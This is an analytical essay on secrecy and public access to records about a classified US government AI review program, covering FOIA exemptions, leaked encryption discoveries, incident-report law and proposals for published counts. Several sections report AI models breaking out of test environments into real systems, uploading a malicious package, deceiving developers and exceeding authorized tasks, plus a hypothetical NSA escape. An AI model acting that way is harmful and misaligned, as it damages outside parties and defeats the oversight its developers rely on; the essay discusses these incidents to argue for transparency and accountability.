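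For the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the agencies cited only the draft executive order in their index, and that draft predates both programs. They listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, even though the Treasury, one of the defendants, was responsible for forming it. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the records may be at an agency that Protect Democracy did not sue, such as the NSA. The agencies may also have missed the records, in which case the group could ask the judge to order a better search.

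### Can terms shared with companies be classified?

The claim under Exemption 1 is surprising because the White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified, and officials had already shown it to companies.

Showing a document to a company does not declassify it. The government routinely gives classified information to contractors whose employees have security clearances, need the information for their work and have signed secrecy agreements. The June order expressly allows agencies to share their classified assessments with AI developers. If everyone who saw the framework had a clearance, the government could have shared it and kept it classified.

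If officials showed the framework to people without clearances, they either broke the rules or did not consider it classified at the time. The public does not know which employees attended the August meeting or what clearances they had. Protect Democracy could reasonably ask the government to address this in its affidavits, since the answer would be a fact, not a prediction about national security.

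The official's remark may have been mistaken, or it may have referred to unclassified parts of the framework. An agency may also have classified the document after the August 7 request, which Executive Order 13526 permits if nobody with authority has already made the information public. A private briefing for companies is probably not a public release.

The remark still gives Protect Democracy contrary evidence of a kind most requesters lack, since a White House official appeared to call the disputed document unclassified. A judge might give it limited weight, because the official was anonymous and said only that "things" were unclassified.

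The D.C. Circuit (2025) restated that the government must also be able to describe the harm. According to Bot Mutiny, the October letter states that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording matches none of the standards for the three classification levels (the Top Secret standard is "exceptionally grave damage"), and it doesn't explain how the damage would occur.

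The government could give a better explanation for withholding some passages. If the framework describes how the government stores and guards unreleased models, a foreign intelligence service could use the details to plan a theft. If it includes the threshold for covered models, releasing it would reveal information that the June order treats as classified. Neither argument applies to a passage that repeats the published order, such as the 30-day limit on government access.

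The claim that ONCD cannot release any of the framework therefore looks weaker than the claim that some of it is classified. To withhold all of it, ONCD would have to show that the rest of the text is "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt parts, a phrase quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. If officials marked the classified portions as the rules require, a reviewer could start by releasing the unclassified paragraphs, unless another exemption covered them.

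### The other claims for the framework

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies or others share with the government under the act. These are, roughly, technical details of attacks and security flaws, and ways of countering them. A policy document that officials wrote does not obviously fit either description. The claim would be more convincing for a passage describing a flaw that a developer had reported.

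Protect Democracy had cited the same act to show why the public urgently needed the records. If the act expired, the group would probably not benefit, because the act's terms would still protect information that companies shared while it was in force.

The government cites the deliberative process, attorney-client and presidential communications privileges under Exemption 5. The deliberative process privilege does not cover final policies, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. Attorney-client privilege would not normally cover terms that officials had discussed with outside companies.

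The presidential communications privilege, which covers communications with the President and his close advisers, is the government's best argument under Exemption 5 because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on development aid that officials had distributed widely as a policy to follow. If the framework tells AI companies how to take part in reviews, it is more like that directive than like private advice to the President.

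Protect Democracy therefore has good arguments against all three exemptions, but it would have to defeat every one that covers a given passage.

### The draft order and the trusted partners

The government has a stronger case for withholding the draft executive order. According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes the draft as including ONCD's discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. Exemption 5 most clearly protects drafts and confidential legal advice.

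Releasing the rest of the draft might do little harm. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, two days before the withheld draft was dated, and that the signed order was nearly identical to the leaked one. A judge could therefore ask the government to release the text that matches the published order and withhold the lawyers' comments. Protect Democracy would gain little from this, since it wants the legal reasoning.

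The names of the trusted partners are also hard to obtain. Businesses often keep their customer lists private, and the government says AI companies submitted these lists for national security purposes. If it promised confidentiality, the Exemption 4 claim is probably sound for most of the names. It would be weaker for a partner that had publicly announced its early access.

Exemption 4 does not protect the government's own decisions unless releasing them would reveal what a company submitted. ONCD could perhaps black out the customers' names and release the name of the model, the conditions of access or the reasons for approval, if the messages contain them. These details would help outsiders judge whether officials were choosing partners consistently.

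Exemption 1 might also apply, since a foreign government could use the names to find companies from which to steal an unreleased model. The government could make a mosaic argument that the 28 messages together reveal a pattern no single message does. But 27 of the 28 records are emails to AI companies, and if officials sent them over unclassified networks, they presumably did not consider them classified at the time. Exemption 3 looks doubtful here too, because a customer's name is not in itself a technical detail of a cyber threat.

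Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6. If the parties do not settle, the next step is normally a motion for summary judgment. Judges in Washington seldom read disputed records in national security cases, but these records total only 60 pages, and the conflicting statements about whether the framework is classified give the judge a reason to read them.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

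The government has said little in public to justify the secrecy beyond its legal claims, but it has a reasonable argument. The review is voluntary, and AI companies may refuse to take part if the customer lists or details of unreleased models they share could become public. Publishing the partners' names could expose them to hackers, and publishing the security arrangements could help someone get around them. The government can also argue that a voluntary framework is an offer to companies and not a set of binding rules that the public has a right to read.

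Protect Democracy replies that the framework affects many people who were never invited to join. One witness in its case, Arthur Rothrock, runs a legal software company that lost access to Anthropic's models in June. He said that around 100 organizations reportedly get early access to covered models, and that he cannot find out whether his competitors are among them or how to apply. The group also argues that without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are favoring particular companies or countries.

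The group contrasts this with how the industry handled an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside research groups had published detailed accounts. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on such failures cannot tell whether the government's review tests for them. They might not be able to tell from the framework's text either, because the tests are in the classified benchmarking process, which the group did not request.

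Publishing part of the framework could meet both sides' main concerns. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the government publish the qualifications for trusted partners and leave the final decisions to officials with clearances. She also wants independent research centers to check the benchmarks, because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Published criteria would let a company such as Rothrock's know whether it could qualify, without revealing anyone's customers.

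Secrecy may also undermine the government's aim of getting developers to participate. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the August meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

### The response in Congress

The five senators sent their letter on August 3, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. They included Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Their nine questions included how the government decides that a model is too dangerous to release and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials document the changes they request to AI models to comply with FOIA and federal records laws. If officials make a decision by phone and never write it down, later requesters cannot get a record of it through FOIA.

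The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also called for a public framework set out in law. The administration can change an executive framework at will, while Congress could require the government to publish the criteria and the number of models it reviews.

Pressure also came from outside Congress. Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to President Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework, and copied the leaders of both parties. Their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that members of Congress needed to see the rest while writing their own AI laws.

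Before the November midterms, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. They won, and will take control in January 2027. FOIA's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could demand the framework without waiting for the lawsuit. The administration could still resist by claiming executive privilege. If the committee obtained the framework, it would have to decide how much of the text to make public.

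## What the public could learn about a classified AI program

The framework lawsuit concerns the government's rules for reviewing AI models. The public also wants to know what the models can do, what has gone wrong with them and how officials decide which risks to accept. In 2026 it learned something about all of these, largely because private companies did much of the work and were free to discuss at least some of it.

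### Capabilities: the weaknesses in encryption

From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and the secret held for months, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. It then came out in little more than a week:

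- **November 30:** The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on possible breakthroughs in cryptography, as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, later recounted.
- **December 2:** The NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. They added that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*. The NSA did not identify the companies or the algorithms, as Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted.
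- **December 3:** The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work at the NSA's request.
- **December 5:** Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates.
- **December 7:** Reuters reported that Google had paused too, and that the NSA was considering wider restrictions.
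- **December 8:** The NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

All of this reached the public through leaks and voluntary announcements. Outside experts could add little. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understood it, the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. If they spoke publicly, they risked losing access to information about the most important event in their field.

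A FOIA request would probably have failed. Someone who asked the NSA in September for its correspondence with AI companies about encryption could have received a Glomar response, like the one the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2012 to a request about the agency's dealings with Google. The Commerce Department office has no secrecy law as broad as the NSA's, but it could have cited Exemption 4 for what the companies submitted. It could also have cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which applies much more clearly to a newly discovered weakness than to the framework.

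The December 2 announcement slightly improves a requester's position. The NSA has officially acknowledged that AI companies disclosed discoveries to it, so it can hardly refuse to say whether it has records of those discoveries. It can still withhold the records' contents.

It is harder for the government to classify a company's discovery than its own. A weakness that Anthropic found with its own model does not clearly count as information the government owns, controls or produced, although the NSA's analysis of it would. The NSA is considering restrictions that could narrow this difference. Geo News reports that they include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and giving the NSA a first look at significant findings. One source said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it. Reuters could not determine whether the restrictions would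 be binding.

If the NSA had found the weaknesses with its own model, no company could have announced them. Mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption by the mid-1970s, but Britain didn't acknowledge this until 1997. By then, academics had independently made the same discoveries and published them.

Whether the months of silence in 2026 were justified depends on when the evidence became strong, which the companies have not revealed. Announcing a weakness can help attackers find it, but the December 2 warning gave no technical details. Replacement encryption standards had also been available since 2024, so officials could perhaps have issued much the same warning earlier. The delay left more data exposed, since the NSA itself said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later.

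### Incidents: break-ins during tests

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

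Anthropic chose to publish this account, though it had reason to expect that outsiders might discover some of it. The owners of the affected systems could have noticed the intrusions, and anyone could have found the package.

If the tests had been part of a classified program, the intrusions would have left the same traces, but the victims might not have learned that an AI model was responsible or who was running it. Employees who explained what had happened could have faced prosecution. A test on a closed government network might leave no trace outside that network, unlike the bomber crash in *Reynolds*, which people on the ground saw.

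Such information can also get out through members of Congress. The public learned about a test at the NSA because a senator with access to secret briefings decided to mention it. According to Chomsky, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, Senator Mark Warner said that the agency's head, General Joshua Rudd, had reported that Mythos 5 got into almost all of the NSA's cyber systems within hours. This happened during controlled testing, so it was evidence of the model's capabilities and the NSA's defenses more than an accident.

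Someone could now request the test report by naming the model and the agency. But a senator's remark is not official acknowledgement by the executive branch, so the NSA might still give a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that the report exists. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes the leaders of the NSA and Cyber Command as having confirmed the break-in. If they did so publicly, that refusal would be much harder to defend. The NSA could still withhold the report itself, which would probably describe weaknesses in the agency's networks.

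### Risk decisions: models held back

The public learned from press reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, and roughly why. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

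Much less is known about the government's decisions. VandeHei reports that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, sometimes slowing their release. He names no source or model and gives no reasons. He attributes these decisions to the administration as a whole, so the NSA may not have made them. They may include the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, which were already public.

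The NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's part in voluntary model testing in August but did not name the companies involved, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

The public also depends on leaks to learn when officials accept a risk. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (April 2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, while senior officials at the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, were insisting that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk". There may have been a good reason for the exception, but the public does not know who approved it or on what conditions.

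A FOIA request for the reasons behind a model's rejection would face several exemptions. The deliberative process privilege would cover the staff recommendations, though not the final decision. The test results might be classified, the developer could claim commercial confidentiality, and the NSA could cite its own secrecy law to withhold almost anything about its activities. The public could also easily miss a rejected model, because few people outside the developer would know it existed.

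### When a contractor holds the records

A model's developer may have the most detailed records of a classified test, but FOIA covers them only if they are agency records. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the agency must have created or obtained the record and must control it when the request arrives.

A record does not become an agency record under the Freedom of Information Act just because an agency has the right to obtain it. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The government could have demanded the data from the researchers but had not done so, and the Supreme Court ruled that the data were not agency records.

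An agency can control records it does not physically possess. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the D.C. Circuit ruled that survey data held by a contractor were agency records because the department had closely supervised the research. The court considered whether the creator had meant to keep control of the data, whether the agency could use and dispose of them as it wished, how much its staff had relied on them, and whether they were part of its files. Congress amended FOIA in 2007 to cover agency records that a contractor maintains for the government for records management.

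These rules would probably apply to an AI program as follows:

| Record | Agency record? |
|---|---|
| An incident report that a contractor delivers to the NSA | Yes |
| NSA files that a cloud company stores for the agency | Yes |
| Test logs on a contractor's computers, if the NSA directs the work and can use the logs as it wishes | Probably |
| Test results that officials read at a developer's office but do not copy | Probably not |
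| A developer's own notes about its model | No, unless the agency obtains them |

An agency could limit what FOIA covers by leaving the detailed evidence with the developer and keeping only a short conclusion. It might do this for good reasons, such as protecting an unreleased model from theft, but the effect on the public would be the same.

A current lawsuit may raise the related question of whether AI prompts stored on contractors' systems are agency records. In July 2026 The War Horse, a nonprofit news organization, requested records of how senior Pentagon officials use generative AI. It sued in September after the department produced nothing. The department offers staff commercial models through its GenAI.mil site, so contractors may run the systems that hold some of the officials' prompts. Prompts that officials write for their work on a department system are probably agency records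 if the department can retrieve them. Officials also cannot necessarily avoid FOIA by using a personal account. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the White House science office could not refuse to search for work emails merely because its director kept them in a private account.

### An incident report written in 2027

Suppose an AI model escapes from a test network at the NSA in the spring of 2027. Investigators finish their report in June and mark it Secret. In September, a journalist who has heard of the incident asks for the report and has to choose between FOIA and mandatory declassification review (MDR).

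| Date | What could happen |
|---|---|
| End of September 2027 | The 20-working-day FOIA deadline passes, and the journalist can sue |
| Spring 2031 | The NSA answers the FOIA request, if it takes its fiscal 2025 median time for complex requests |
| June 2037 | The report's classification ends, if the official who classified it used the 10-year default |
| About 2038 to 2046 | ISCAP rules, if the journalist chose MDR and her appeal takes 10 to 18 years |
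| December 31, 2052 | The report is automatically declassified, if it is a permanent record and no exemption applies |
| December 31, 2077 | An exempted report reaches the 50-year limit |
| December 31, 2102 | A report exempted again reaches the 75-year limit, which ISCAP can agree to extend |

The NSA would most likely refuse the FOIA request. Its answer might come before 2031 if the journalist sued, or if the agency refused to confirm that the report existed. In a lawsuit, a judge would probably accept a plausible explanation of why the report was classified.

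The MDR dates are based roughly on how long the appeals panel took to decide some appeals in fiscal 2024 and 2026. If the panel first had to clear its whole queue at its recent pace, the report would be automatically declassified before the panel got to the appeal.

The NSA could justify an exemption in 2052 if the report revealed a weakness that still existed or an intelligence method still in use. Few reports of AI incidents should meet the stricter test for secrecy after 2077. But even the 2031 answer would come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the model, because developers would have replaced it many times by then.

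The report might also be destroyed before 2052. The National Archives generally lets agencies destroy records of computer security incidents three years after they finish following up, though agencies may keep them longer if they need to. If the NSA treated the escape as a routine security incident, it could lawfully destroy the file in the early 2030s. An agency must keep requested records while the request or a related lawsuit is pending, so even an unsuccessful request could at least delay their destruction.

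### What AI inventories and incident laws leave out

Federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but these do not cover most national security work. The White House budget office's April 2025 memo on AI, M-25-21, required agencies to update their inventories every year and post a public version. It exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from this requirement, and none of the memo applied to AI in national security systems. A civilian department might therefore list a chatbot it uses to summarize documents, while the NSA does not have to list anything.

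State laws on AI incidents apply to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, generally gives developers 72 hours.

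California's law leaves several gaps for a classified program:

- The duty to report falls on the developer, which may not know what happened to its model on a government network.
- The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.
- A company with a classified contract could not lawfully send secret details to state officials who lacked clearances.
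- The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state is to publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027, but must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

The law might not have required Anthropic to report its four break-ins, even though they were unclassified. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Anthropic reported no such harm and found no concealment. Its voluntary account was therefore probably more informative than any report the law would have required.

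### Counts, summaries and shorter secrecy

Congress could require agencies to publish yearly figures on their classified AI work, as it does for surveillance. The most useful would be the numbers of models tested, serious incidents, and overrides (cases in which an official approved a model or use despite a failed test or a rule against it). An official count of the models the government had rejected would also replace VandeHei's "several."

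Intelligence oversight offices already publish this kind of information. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community lists 1,177 hotline contacts, 318 complaints and seven submissions marked as an "urgent concern" over six months. The office keeps further details in a classified version. It used to write an unclassified report with a classified annex, but now writes two reports so that each makes sense on its own.

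An inspector general could also check agencies' AI figures, but the figures might still be incomplete. The same office says it faced substantive delays in getting information from intelligence agencies, despite its legal right to direct access.

The figures would also need careful definitions. A single evaluation of a model can involve thousands of automated trials, so agencies could report an impressive number of "tests" without revealing how many models they had examined. Counting models would be better. Agencies would also have to decide in advance whether a model's failed attempt to leave its test network counts as an incident. The FBI's uncounted searches show that a published total can be wrong for years because officials did not realize that something belonged in it.

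Congress would also have to ask how many AI models failed review and went into use anyway, not just how many passed. It already requires a yearly report on software flaws that agencies find and then disclose so that someone can fix them. The first unclassified report, for 2023, gave a total of 39 but left out how many flaws the government had kept secret for its own use.

The number of overrides may be the most valuable figure because it shows how often officials set aside their own safeguards. A 2024 budget office memo, since replaced, set a precedent by requiring civilian agencies to publish a summary of each waiver they granted from its minimum practices for risky uses of AI. A classified program could publish the number of overrides and the rank of the officials who approved them, even if it kept the reasons secret.

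Unclassified summaries of incidents would help more than counts, because other developers could learn from them. The main lesson of Anthropic's break-ins was that a test network was connected to the internet when everyone, including the model, had been told otherwise. An agency could publish a finding like that without revealing which flaws the model had exploited. The UK AI Security Institute has already published an investigation of an incident in its own testing, though its work is less secret than the NSA's. The agency would choose what to include in the summaries, so an inspector general or another independent reviewer would need to compare them with the full reports.

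Such reviewers could come from federally funded research centers, which Mingyan Liu suggests using in a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department. They do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the government, so they would be better placed to find technical errors than to expose an agency that funds them.

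Officials can already choose a declassification date or event earlier than the 10-year default, so shorter classification periods would not require a new law. They could set a test result to be declassified when the model is publicly released or when the flaw the test revealed is fixed. They could set an incident report to be declassified after two or three years.

The drawback of early declassification is that some weaknesses outlast the model in which testers found them. A method for getting around one model's safeguards may work on its successors, so agencies would need to keep some passages secret for longer. They could give those passages a later declassification date than the rest of the report. Early declassification would also achieve little if the report stayed in an agency's files, so Congress or the President would have to require agencies to publish it once it was no longer secret.

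### Whether counts would help rivals

The government could object that even totals are useful to a foreign intelligence service. If the number of models the NSA designated as covered frontier models rose from two to nine in a year, China could infer that American developers had crossed an important threshold. It might also take a sudden rise in incidents as a sign that a new system was unreliable or worth trying to attack.

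This objection is stronger for AI than for surveillance because only a few companies build the most advanced models. The total number of surveillance targets reveals nothing about any one of them, but if the government reported that it had rejected one model, competitors and foreign analysts might work out which one. That figure could then expose a company's confidential plans as well as the government's judgment.

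Agencies can reduce this risk by publishing ranges, such as "one to five", and by waiting a year to publish them. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 similarly lets companies report, in broad bands, how many secret surveillance orders they received. Agencies could also combine figures for several companies or kinds of test. The figures would be less precise, but readers could still see whether the government had overridden its safeguards rarely or often.

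The objection is also hard to reconcile with what officials and companies have already disclosed. On December 2 the government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption, and three days later two of the companies identified themselves. A rival could learn far more from these disclosures than from a delayed count of tests. The government evidently decided that warning people was worth the risk. It made a similar concession on intelligence spending: it long argued that publishing yearly totals would help adversaries, but it has now published them for nearly two decades.

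Counts would be hardest to publish for a program whose existence is secret, because any count, even zero, would confirm that the program exists. Agencies could include such programs in a single total for all their AI work. That would keep the programs secret, but nobody outside the agencies could tell whether a particular incident had been counted or which program had caused it.
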